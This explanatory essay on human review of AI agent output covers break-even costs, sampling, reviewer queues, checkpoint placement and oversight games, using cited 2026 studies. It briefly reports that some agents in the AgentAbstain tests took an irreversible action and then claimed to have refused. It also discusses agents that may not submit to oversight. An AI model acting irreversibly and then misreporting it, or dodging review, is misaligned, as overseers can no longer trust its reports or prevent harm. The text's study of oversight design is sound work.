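Suppose 2 per cent of the firm's reports contain an error, a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors, a review costs $5, and a published error costs $300. A review then prevents 0.02 × 0.60 × $300 = $3.60 of losses on average. The firm would lose an average of $1.40 per review, so it should not review these reports.

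The catch rate changes whether the firm should review. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses a simpler rule, in which a review always prevents the loss and the firm reviews whenever the probability of a fault is higher than the cost of review divided by the loss. With these numbers, the threshold would be 1.7 per cent, and the firm would review. With a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of faults, the threshold is 2.8 per cent. A firm that assumes perfect reviewers would lose money by reviewing reports with a fault probability between the two thresholds.

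The probability of an error is often estimated by model checkers, which may disagree. If one estimates 1 per cent and another 5 per cent, the average of 3 per cent justifies a review, but averaging is not always the right way to combine estimates. Using the wrong method costs money only when it changes whether the case is reviewed.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the share of errors before and after review. Review is worthwhile only if the difference exceeds the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. In the example, review reduces errors from 2 to 0.8 per cent. If the reviewer also introduces an error into one correct report in 200, about 1.3 per cent of reports still contain errors after review, and the saving falls from $3.60 to $2.13.

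The loss is usually the hardest number to estimate, but a firm can instead calculate the loss at which its decision would change, here $5 / (0.02 × 0.60), or about $417. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends a similar break-even figure for judging whether an AI tool saves time, because readers can compare it with their own stakes. Many firms could say whether a wrong revenue figure costs them more than $417, even though few know the cost to within $50.

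The effort a review takes depends on the kind of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026) contrasts extracting fields from a document, where checking takes much less effort than doing the work, with tasks that rest on judgement, where checking can take nearly as much effort as deciding. An AI tool can save effort on the first kind of work even if people check everything.

False alarms add another cost. If *f* is the share of correct cases that the reviewer wrongly rejects and *a* is the cost of each wrong rejection, the rule becomes

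*p* × *c* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *a*.

When errors are rare, even a careful reviewer can raise many false alarms, because nearly every report she sees is correct. If 98 per cent of reports are correct, she rejects 5 per cent of those, and each costs $20 to redo, false alarms add an average of 98 cents to the cost of each review.

### When one output feeds several models

Now suppose that the output is a table of figures, and that three models each use it to write a different report. In the unchecked chain in *The Hallucination Snowball*, 60.7 per cent of planted errors survived to the final text. If the same share survives in each report and each wrong report costs $300, the expected loss from one error in the table is

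3 × 0.607 × $300 ≈ $546.

A review of the table now saves 0.02 × 0.60 × $546 = $6.56, which is more than its $5 cost. The review is still worth its cost at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, but not at 10 per cent. If only two models used the table, the saving would be $4.37, so the firm should not review it.

This supports the argument that more interaction calls for more review, but the need for review depends on the number of separate losses an error can cause. A pipeline of ten models that ends in one report has only one $300 loss to prevent. Reviewing the three models is worthwhile because they produce three reports, each of which can cause a loss.

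Adding up the losses overstates the total if they overlap. The three reports may go to the same subscriber, who sells her shares once and loses $300 whether one report is wrong or all three are. If errors survive independently in each report, the chance that at least one report is wrong is 1 − 0.393³, or 93.9 per cent. The expected loss is then $282 and a review saves only $3.38, so the firm should not review.

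The combined loss can also be larger than the sum of the separate losses. A subscriber who reads about the same rapid growth in three reports may mistake them for three independent sources and invest far more than she would have after reading one. In a feedback loop, it isn't clear how many losses to add. If the firm stores the false figure and reuses it each year, the error can cause a new loss every year until somebody corrects it.

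### How long to look

Lijo uses a result from the theory of search to model how long a reviewer should spend on a report. If the report contains an error the reviewer hasn't found yet, the reviewer has the same probability of finding it in each additional minute. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it adds 600 minutes of work later. Each error found therefore saves 590 minutes, not counting the time spent reviewing.

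The reviewer should continue as long as the next minute saves more than a minute on average, which it does until the chance of an undiscovered error falls to 5/590, or 0.85 per cent. She should spend about 4.3 minutes on each report if 2 per cent of reports start with an error, and 12.3 minutes if 10 per cent do. In both cases, she misses errors in 0.85 per cent of reports.

In this model, cutting the AI's error rate from 10 per cent to 2 per cent makes the work faster but no more accurate. Accuracy improves only once the error rate is below 0.85 per cent, when checking is no longer worthwhile. This result depends on the assumed shape of the search. When Lijo tried other shapes, the share of errors let through changed with the quality of the AI.

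In the model, if an AI's true error rate is above 8.5 per cent and the reviewer believes it is only a tenth as high, she saves about 12 minutes per report, but the additional errors make the whole process 33.5 minutes slower. Believing the rate is ten times its true value wastes only about seven minutes. A reviewer who is unsure of the error rate should therefore check more rather than less.

Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures per brief against company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. The experiment used one model and no people, but the work was nearly the same as in the filing chain. A firm could easily make this mistake by quoting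 last year's error rate in a reviewer's instructions.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

When Lijo gave the AI reviewer different true error rates, it switched from checking almost nothing to checking almost everything near the point where checking became worthwhile, rather than gradually checking more as the rates rose. The statistician W. Edwards Deming had derived a rule of this form for factories. If *p* is the share of defective parts, *k*₁ the cost of inspecting a part and *k*₂ the cost of repairing a product that contains a defective one, the factory should inspect every part when *p* is greater than *k*₁/*k*₂, and none when it is smaller.

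Inspecting half the parts is never best because every inspection has the same expected gain or loss. The firm loses $1.40 each time it reviews a $300 report, so it would lose $7,000 by reviewing 5,000 reports and $14,000 by reviewing 10,000. It gains $1.56 from each review of a table that feeds three models, so it should review all the tables.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the assumptions behind the rule. The rule applies to one kind of part, replacements are available, and the factory tests every finished product before shipping it. A product fails that test if and only if the part is defective. The filing chain violates this last assumption, because a report that gives revenue of $540 million instead of $504 million looks fine at the end. For such a chain, *k*₂ has to include the harm an error does after publication as well as the cost of repair.

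The rule also assumes a stable error rate. Deming wrote in *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan 1969* (1969) that a process's capability can be calculated only "once a state of control is reached", meaning its results vary randomly around a steady level. Factories check for this with control charts, plotting the share of defects in each batch and investigating when it moves outside its usual range.

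Systems of interacting models often have no steady error rate, because replacing a model or gradual changes in the notes can alter how the whole system behaves. Errors also come in bursts, since a single mistake in shared notes can spoil hundreds of reports in one evening. The average error rate for a year may therefore differ from the rate in every week of that year.

### Why random samples are worth paying for

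Suppose the firm produces 1,000 reports a week. In 49 weeks of the year, 1 per cent of reports contain an error, but for three consecutive weeks after a change in the shared notes, 18 per cent do. The average over the year is about 2 per cent, so under Deming's rule the firm reviews nothing. That is correct for 49 weeks, but in the other three each $5 review would have saved $32.40 on average.

The firm could instead review 20 random reports a week for $100, and review every report once it finds two or more errors in a week's sample. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors, the chance of finding at least two is about 65 per cent in a bad week and 0.6 per cent in an ordinary one, so a false alert would occur about once in three years. An alert after the first bad week would let the firm gain $27.40 on each of the next 2,000 reports, or $54,800 in total. With a 65 per cent chance of an alert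 that week, the expected gain is about $35,600, compared with $5,200 for a year of sampling.

Most of the sampled reports aren't worth reviewing for their own sake. The firm reviews them to find out whether the error rate has changed. That information has no value in Deming's calculation, where the factory already knows the rate. The sample has to be random because a firm that reviews only the reports its programs flag learns how many of those are wrong, but nothing about errors in the reports they don't flag.

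If a firm's reviewer finds no errors in 300 independent reports, the firm can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. As with test runs, *n* error-free cases give an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*. To show that the error rate is below 0.85 per cent, the point at which checking stops being worthwhile in Lijo's example, a firm would need 352 error-free reports.

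This calculation assumes that the reviewer would have found every error. If she catches 60 per cent of them, the 1 per cent limit applies only to the errors she can find, and the limit for all errors is about 1.7 per cent. Audits that measure the error rate therefore need more care than routine reviews.

It also assumes that the cases are independent. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *READY or Not* that samples often contain clusters, such as several cases from the same patient or customer, and that the analysis has to treat each cluster as a unit. Suppose the 300 reports cover 30 companies, with ten reports each, and the chain gets either all of a company's reports right or all of them wrong. The firm then has only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit rises from 1 to 9.5 per cent. If the correlation within each company is only 0.3, the sample is equivalent to about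 81 independent reports and the limit is 3.6 per cent.

Connected models create such clusters whenever several reports depend on the same table or notes. Fifty correct reports written from one correct table count as roughly one observation of the model that extracted the table. Results from an error-free sample also may no longer apply once the system changes. Chatrath and colleagues require a new evaluation after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles, and such changes may be frequent in a system of ten models.

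### Which cases to review first

Few firms can afford every review that would save more than it costs. If reviewers have time for only 50 cases a day, the firm should give them the 50 with the largest expected saving. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves this for reviews that each use the same amount of the budget, and adds that the firm should stop before 50 if reviewing the next case would cost more than it saves. Because the firm reviews the most valuable cases first, each addition to the budget saves less than the one before.

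When reviews take different amounts of time, the saving per minute matters. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank cases by

risk × repairability × impact ÷ cost.

Risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong. Repairability measures how clearly the available evidence shows what to change. Park and colleagues give a wrong number a repairability of 1 because the correct one is in the source. They give a claim that overstates a finding's scope only 0.09, because a reviewer may see that it goes too far without knowing what it should say. With an 80 per cent risk and an impact of 2, the overstated claim scores 0.8 × 0.09 × 2 = 0.14. A number with a 30 per cent risk and an impact of 1 scores 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.30, so it is reviewed first if the two reviews cost the same.

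Park and colleagues tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. They compared a queue ordered by risk alone with one ordered by the full formula, with capacity to review 144 answers (20 per cent) in each case. Nearly all the answers reviewed in both queues were wrong, but the benchmark's rules could repair about 43 of them in the risk-only queue and about 102 in the other. After repair, 88.1 per cent of all wrong answers were still exposed with the risk-only queue, compared with 71.6 per cent with the full formula.

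No human reviewers took part, and the result depends on counting only corrected answers as successes. A reviewer who can't correct an answer can often still stop it from going out. If that also counts as a success, the two queues perform almost equally, leaving 60.5 and 60.0 per cent of the wrong answers unreviewed. Weighted by severity, the full ranking left 66.8 per cent of errors unreviewed, compared with 54.9 per cent under risk alone. In a detailed run, the full ranking reviewed none of the overstated claims.

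The repairability scores are assumptions too. When Park and colleagues raised the two ratings behind each score by 0.2, the full ranking did slightly worse than ranking by risk alone. The formula is most useful where a published answer has to be right, as in a required filing, and less useful where the firm can withhold a doubtful answer.

Once an agent has acted, repairing an error may be harder than finding it. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough to repair only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after the restore. In those cases, a reviewer would have had to rewrite the plan, which takes more time than rejecting an action.

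### How well a model identifies its own doubtful cases

Any ranking needs an estimate of risk, and some models provide better estimates than others. Chatrath and colleagues studied this with READY, a method for finding the policy that reaches a required reliability with the least review. They gave 16 systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer. Answers above a confidence threshold were accepted without review, and the rest went to a reviewer.

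GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To meet a reliability target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6 per cent. Sonnet 5 was better at giving its wrong answers low confidence. Judging by the reported totals, about 84 per cent of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were correct, compared with 78 per cent of GPT-5.4's.

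Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on 375 cases and tested it on the other 375. They aimed for 81 per cent on the first half to leave a margin for chance. Reaching that figure by reviewing random cases would have meant reviewing about 48 per cent of them for either system. Using the stated confidence to choose cases reduced the amount of review for both systems, but the reduction was about twice as large with Sonnet 5 as with the other.

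The reviewers in this study were hypothetical. Chatrath and colleagues assumed they would resolve 90 per cent of the cases they received, but the cases a model is least sure of may also be the hardest for people. They calculated that reviewers would need a success rate of at least 67.7 per cent for Sonnet 5 and 80.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants using the better interface judged 77.1 per cent of answers correctly. If clinicians had the same success rate on these cases, they would meet the minimum for Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.4.

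Small differences in review rates at a single target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's stated confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did, yet 61.9 per cent of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9 per cent of MiniMax's. Models tend to repeat a few confidence values, so only a few thresholds are possible. The nearest one for Qwen gave 87.4 per cent reliability, far above the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person.

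### The queue in front of the reviewer

Reviewers must also have time for cases when they arrive. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from the condition that the number of cases multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If it does, reviewers either skip cases or spend less time on each. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promoted examiners get fewer hours per application. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

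Hiring more reviewers only postpones the problem if the number of cases keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year. At 30 per cent, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays it by 2.6 years. Naito has in mind institutions such as patent offices and courts, which can't control how much people submit. A firm that decides how many filings its models process can stop adding more.

Even with enough reviewers on average, cases may wait a long time, because they arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to teams that check AI output. The average wait before a review starts is

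*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × *s*,

where *ρ* is utilisation (the share of the time the reviewer is busy), *s* is the average length of a review, and *v* measures how much that length varies. If all reviews take equally long, *v* is 0. If their lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, *v* is 1. The table applies the formula to one reviewer whose reviews take six minutes on average and vary exponentially.

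| Utilisation | Cases per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 8 | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 | 114 minutes |

Going from 8 to 9.5 cases an hour adds an hour and a half to the average wait. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average waits would be half as long. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently. Agents that finish two hundred filings in the same evening send them in bursts, which makes the wait longer at the same utilisation.

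Errors that reviewers miss lengthen the queue when they need repair later. In an example by Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes a person an hour without AI. With AI, it takes half an hour to check, but in 15 per cent of cases a missed error later requires more than two hours of additional work. The average time per task falls from 60 to 51 minutes, but the times vary much more, so with one new task every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 to 42 minutes. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the lower average outweighs the greater variation and the queue is shorter with AI.

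Waiting also changes the break-even rule, because each review delays the cases behind it. For the reviewer in the table, each additional case adds about 2.4 hours of waiting at 80 per cent utilisation, summed over the queue, and about 40 hours at 95 per cent. If each hour of delay costs the firm 50 cents, a $5 review costs $6.20 in total at 80 per cent and about $25 at 95 per cent. The review of the table that feeds three models saves $6.56, so it is worthwhile at 80 per cent utilisation but not at 95 per cent.

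### Why busy reviewers check less

A reviewer who takes these delays into account will check less when she is busy. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model she should examine an output only if its risk of error is above

*θ*/(*κK*),

where *θ* is the cost of using an hour of her time, including the delay to other cases, *κ* is the rate at which checking removes the remaining risk, and *K* is the loss from an error that escapes.

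Suppose an error costs $300 and takes ten minutes to find on average, so *κ* is 6 per hour. When an hour of her time costs $50, the threshold is 2.8 per cent. If a longer queue raises that cost to $100, the threshold doubles to 5.6 per cent, and a report with a 4 per cent risk now goes out unchecked. The longer queue also reduces the time spent on riskier reports, so one with a 10 per cent risk gets 5.9 minutes of checking instead of 12.8.

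This reviewer is as capable at the end of the day as at the beginning, unlike the reviewer in Turan's simulation, who gets tired. She checks less because each minute she spends on a case now holds up more of the others. Telling her to be more careful wouldn't help unless the firm also accepted longer waits, sent her fewer cases or hired another reviewer.

Busy periods, such as the end of a quarter, often bring more difficult cases, so the threshold for review can rise just when there are more errors to find. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in their model, the queue grew and the threshold rose from 10.6 to 32.9 per cent. Many drafts that the reviewer would previously have checked then went through unchecked.

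These results describe an ideal reviewer, and Bartolucci and Vivo did not test them on real ones. They also assume that delay does harm. If nobody needs the reports before morning, a long queue at night is no reason to check them less, and the firm should tell its reviewers so. Where people may try to get something past the reviewer, a fixed threshold is dangerous because an attacker can learn to stay just below it. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some checks random, which would also give the firm the sample it needs to measure its error rate.

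### Losses too large to average

The break-even rule works best for losses that are frequent enough to measure and small enough to absorb. Suppose an agent that makes payments could cause a loss of $30 million. If a review costs $5 and catches 60 per cent of errors, it is worth its cost when the chance of such an error is more than one in 3.6 million. To show by sampling that the chance is lower, the firm would need almost 11 million cases without such an error. At 200 cases a day, that would take about 150 years, and the agents would change within the first year. The rule still gives an answer here, but it relies on a probability that nobody can measure.

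Very different risks can also have the same expected cost. A firm that makes a hundred $300 errors a year loses $30,000 a year on average, and so does a firm with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $30 million. The first firm can budget for its losses, but the second may not survive its first loss. READY allows for this with an optional limit on severe losses, for example on the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of outcomes. In the worst 1 per cent of years, the average loss would be less than $40,000 for the first firm, if its errors were independent, and $3 million for the second.

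A firm can also underestimate a loss because others would pay most of it. If it owns $2 million and causes a loss of $30 million, at least $28 million falls on customers, creditors or the public. A firm that counted only its own money when deciding how much to review would review too little.

Naito argues that where errors can do severe or irreversible harm, the number of serious failures matters, not the share of cases that fail. If better models halve the error rate while the number of cases triples, failures rise by 50 per cent.

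Reviewing every case reduces the risk of a ruinous error but doesn't eliminate it. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors would reduce a yearly chance of ruin from one in 1,000 to one in 2,500. If a firm can't survive a $30 million mistake, it can also cap the total its agents can pay out in a day, which limits the loss even when the reviewer misses the error.

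## Where in the system to put the review

A firm that can review each run of its models twice still has to decide when to do it. It can review the plan at the start, a handoff in the middle, an irreversible action, or the finished output. The reviewer can catch different errors at each point.

### Four places for a review

A plan is short, and a mistake in it affects everything that follows. If an agent plans to compare this year's filing with the wrong earlier year, a reviewer can fix that in one sentence. Once the report exists, someone has to redo the growth rates and the text. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how an agent can make an unverified assumption at its second step and build later steps on it, typically without recording the assumption. A plan is therefore more useful to a reviewer if the agent has to list its assumptions. But reviewing the plan can't catch errors that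 models make while carrying it out, such as an extractor turning a revenue figure of 504 into 540.

A review at the first handoff, where the automatic checks in *The Hallucination Snowball* detected the most errors, can catch that slip. It won't catch later errors, such as the editor deleting a caveat.

A reviewer who checks just before an irreversible action can still prevent harm from any earlier mistake she finds. A review of the final output may come too late. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when not to act, gives the example of an AI travel agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent should check that a window seat is available before it cancels. Some of the agents tested took an irreversible action first and then claimed to have refused. If that happened in the flight example, a reviewer who read only the final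 answer would think the original booking was safe.

A reviewer can judge whether the parts fit together and answer the question only by reading the final output. If that output is a report that hasn't been sent yet, the review also comes before the irreversible step of sending it.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends concentrating human attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than the one who ordered it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether builders do this. The paper's audit covered 63 research papers and other public documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed tool use, six clearly showed where checkpoints were placed, and two clearly showed recovery from a wrong action. Some builders may have such controls without describing them publicly.

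### Why the gaps between reviews should not shrink

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask where to put a fixed number of reviews in a long piece of work. One agent produces something in *T* stages, such as the sections of a paper, and a person reviews the draft after *K* of them. The person knows what the result should be, but the agent has only an incomplete description. The model makes three main assumptions:

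- At the *r*th stage after a review, the agent's expected error is *e*(*r*), which grows with *r* because the agent gradually loses track of what the person wants. The growth is the same after every review.
- A review reduces the errors made since the previous review to a fixed fraction *f* of their size.
- A later review costs more, because the reviewer has a longer draft to read.

The best schedule minimises the remaining error plus the cost of the reviews. Let *d*₀ be the number of stages up to the first review, *d*₁ the number between the first and the second, and so on. Luo and Ding prove that every best schedule satisfies

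*d*₀ ≤ *d*₁ ≤ … ≤ *d*ₖ₋₁, where *k* = *K*.

Swapping two gaps shows why. If a schedule has a gap of three stages before a gap of two, exchanging them leaves the total error unchanged, because the error depends only on the lengths of the gaps. But the review between them now comes one stage earlier, when there is less to read, so the new schedule takes less work. If every review took the same amount of work, the swap would make no difference, and Luo and Ding show that the gaps would then differ by at most one stage.

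The theorem covers only gaps that end in a review, including the one from the start to the first review. It places no condition on the stretch after the last review, which can be longer or shorter than the gaps, or absent. Nobody corrects the work in that stretch, so its error counts in full. For practical use, Luo and Ding suggest ending with a review of the finished work, but the theorem doesn't require it.

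Suppose a system has six stages and two reviews. The error is 1 at the first stage after a review, 2 at the second, and so on. A review halves the error, and reviewing after stage *s* costs 0.3 × *s*. The table compares five of the 15 possible schedules.

| Reviews after stages | Gaps ending in a review | Stages after the last review | Error | Review cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 2, 3 | 1 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
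| 2 and 4 | 2, 2 | 2 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 and 5 | 3, 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 7.9 |
| 3 and 6 | 3, 3 | 0 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 4 | 11.0 | 0.9 | 11.9 |

The first row is the best of all 15. Its first review halves errors of 1 and 2, which leaves 1.5. The second halves errors of 1, 2 and 3, which leaves 3, and the last stage adds an uncorrected error of 1. Reviewing after stages 3 and 5 leaves the same total error but costs 0.3 more.

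Here reviewing the finished work isn't worthwhile, because a review at stage 5 already keeps the last stage's error small. But if a review removed 90 per cent of the error instead of half, the two best schedules would both end with a review after stage 6. If each additional stage added more than 3 to the cost of a review, the best schedule would put both reviews after stages 1 and 2.

### Two experiments with simulated reviewers

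Luo and Ding tried several schedules on two tasks, each with ten steps and three reviews. In the first, an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 machine-learning papers from their titles and abstracts. In the second, an agent built ten web pages. Quality is a score from 1 to 10. Review workload is the average number of tokens the reviewer read in the first task, and the sum of the step numbers in the second.

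| Reviews after steps | Related work: quality | Related work: cost | Web pages: quality | Web pages: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

On related work, three reviews helped wherever they were placed, and their placement made little difference to quality. The five scores differed by at most 0.20, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18. Early reviews took less work because the drafts were shorter.

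Placement mattered more for the web pages. In Luo and Ding's table, the schedule with reviews after steps 1, 2 and 3 scored lower on quality than the late schedule, although their text says the late schedule was the worst of the five. Leaving the last seven steps unreviewed seems to have harmed quality about as much as waiting seven steps for the first review.

The experiments are a weak test of the theorem. Only the late schedule, with gaps of 7, 1 and 1, breaks the theorem's rule. The schedule that Luo and Ding call uniform has gaps of 2, 3 and 3, so it obeys the rule. The experiments also involved no people. In each task, one language model acted as both the reviewer and the judge, and the reviewer could see the paper's real related-work section or the full design brief.

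Human reviewers often have no such document, even in their heads. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often find out what they want only by seeing results. For example, a manager may realise that refunds need human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. An early review is worth less to her than it is in the model, because she can't yet say what is wrong.

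The model also has only one agent. When several agents work in parallel, each has its own time since the last review, and correcting one doesn't correct the others. The model also treats error as a gradual drift away from what somebody wants, whereas the false 540 is fully wrong from the first handoff. That figure is worth checking early because it becomes harder to find later, which is a different reason from the theorem's.

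### When nobody can undo the action

Reviewing before irreversible actions can conflict with the nonuniformity principle. Suppose an agent works in six stages and pays one supplier in stage 5 and another in stage 6. To check each payment beforehand, a person must review after stages 4 and 5. The gaps are then 4 and 1, which the theorem rules out. With the numbers from the example, this schedule totals 9.2, compared with 7.6 for the best one.

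The conflict comes from the assumption that a review repairs the work done since the last one. This is reasonable for a draft still on the firm's computers, but not for a payment that has left the account, because a later review can't undo any of the error. The firm should therefore space its reviews by the principle when a later review could still repair the work, and put a review before any action whose errors it couldn't repair, even if the last review was recent. In the filing chain, only the mailing is irreversible, so with two reviews per run, the firm can check the extracted table and then the report just before it is mailed.

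Many actions fall between fully reversible and fully irreversible. *CASEL* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: reading, reversible, compensable and irreversible. The firm can make up for a compensable action afterwards, for example with a refund. The class determines which safeguards the system can use. It can test a reversible change in an isolated copy, but never an irreversible commitment. Human approval is available for compensable and irreversible actions, although *CASEL* does not require it every time. The system multiplies the estimated probability of an error by its severity, and if the result is low enough, it may carry out even an irreversible action directly. This method is close to the break-even rule and fails in the same way when the estimate is wrong.

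*POLAR* (2026) describes research that treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Its own method works out the steps that would undo an action and makes them available before anyone approves the action. A reviewer can quickly approve a deletion that one command would undo, but she has reason to look harder if undoing it would take a call to every customer.

A firm can also make actions more reversible. For example, if its mail program holds every message for ten minutes, a reviewer has that long to cancel a wrong one.

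### Correcting a loop and its store

The effects of an error in a feedback loop can outlast its correction. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which engineers can always roll back by deleting the later part, from changes to the outside world, which they can reverse only in part. By this distinction, a shared store is part of the outside world, so rolling back an agent does not undo its changes to the store.

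A reviewer who finds the false 540 while the filing chain is running has to correct both the model and the folder of finished reports. A corrected model will read the figure again if it is still in the folder, much as the AI Village agents kept finding traces of a list that never existed, and a model that still has 540 in its context may write it back after the folder is corrected. The reviewer therefore has to pause everything that can write to the folder, correct the stored figure and whatever the models calculated from it, and then restart the models that read the false figure. This requires a record of which models read and wrote each entry.

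A loop also has no natural last stage to review. A limit can create one by pausing the loop until a person has reviewed it. A limit on rounds might send a text to a person after the writer and the editor have exchanged it five times. A limit on spending catches loops that run through many agents without any one agent exceeding its limit on rounds. A limit on price catches prices that rise too far within a few rounds. A pause at 50 per cent above the last price a person approved would have stopped the two booksellers' programs in the second round.

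### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Financial exchanges already use automatic pauses. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what is known as the flash crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, is the official account. It centres on a large sale of E-Mini futures, contracts on the S&P 500 share index.

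WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains how the loop worked. The seller's program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade very rapidly, bought the contracts and then sold them aggressively. Their sales raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves because too few other buyers were left. The whole sale took about 20 minutes. The same seller had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that also took account of price and time.

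At 2:45:28 p.m., a safety mechanism at the futures exchange automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. According to the official report, as quoted by Drum (2010), selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange and has an interest in defending its mechanism, says the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders. In a more detailed account, it says the price rose by more than 40 points in the three minutes after trading resumed.

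Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong, and nobody repaired the selling program during the pause. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program went on selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising. The pause helped because it gave outside buyers time to return. When a writer model and an editor model keep revising the same text, there is no outsider to step in. They would probably carry on as before after five seconds, so their pause should last until a person ends it.

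The pause also covered only one of the connected markets, and a second shortage of buyers began in individual shares at about the same time. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that regulators approved a rule in June 2010 under which all US exchanges stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moves by 10 per cent within five minutes. An advisory committee later concluded that the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

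### Letting the agent ask

If the firm fixes a checkpoint in advance, it may fall where nothing is wrong. The firm can instead let the agent request a review when it needs one. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between the agent and a human. At each step, an existing model, which is not retrained, proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to carry it out ("play") or request a review ("ask"), and at the same time the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can let the action proceed, replace it or shut the system down. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

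In the main version, the agent and the human receive the same reward. They lose a large amount if an unsafe action goes ahead, and a small amount whenever the agent asks or the human oversees. In one test, a simple grid with patches of lava, the penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If oversight always prevents the unsafe action, it is worth the combined penalty of 0.2 whenever the chance of such an action is above 0.4 per cent.

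Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking cannot make the human worse off. If the two share a reward, this follows immediately, because whatever is better for one is better for the other. The guarantee therefore depends on assuming that the agent's interests match the human's, and a small mismatch can weaken it greatly. If each side's reward may differ from the shared one by 0.1 per step, and future rewards count 1 per cent less with each step, the human could lose up to 40 under the guarantee, nearly as much as the penalty for an unsafe action.

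In the game, the human also can't stop an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati designed it this way to represent systems where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, and they acknowledge that safety then depends on the agent submitting to oversight voluntarily. A gate before a payment doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, as long as software outside the agent enforces the gate.

Their main experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools, for example to give guests access to a smart lock. They trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter language model to play the agent and another to play the human. After training, the agent asked in 99.4 per cent of risky situations and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. This shows that a model can learn when to ask in scenarios like these, but not how much harm a real reviewer would prevent, because the next step was always safe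 when the agent asked and the human oversaw. If a person caught only 54 per cent of errors, as in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 46 per cent would still get through even if the agent asked every time.

An agent may also fail to ask because it expects the request to achieve nothing. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is giving way, but its supervisor can't see this. She believes there is a 30 per cent chance of danger. A safe grasp is worth 430 to her and a dangerous one costs 840, so she expects to gain

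0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49,

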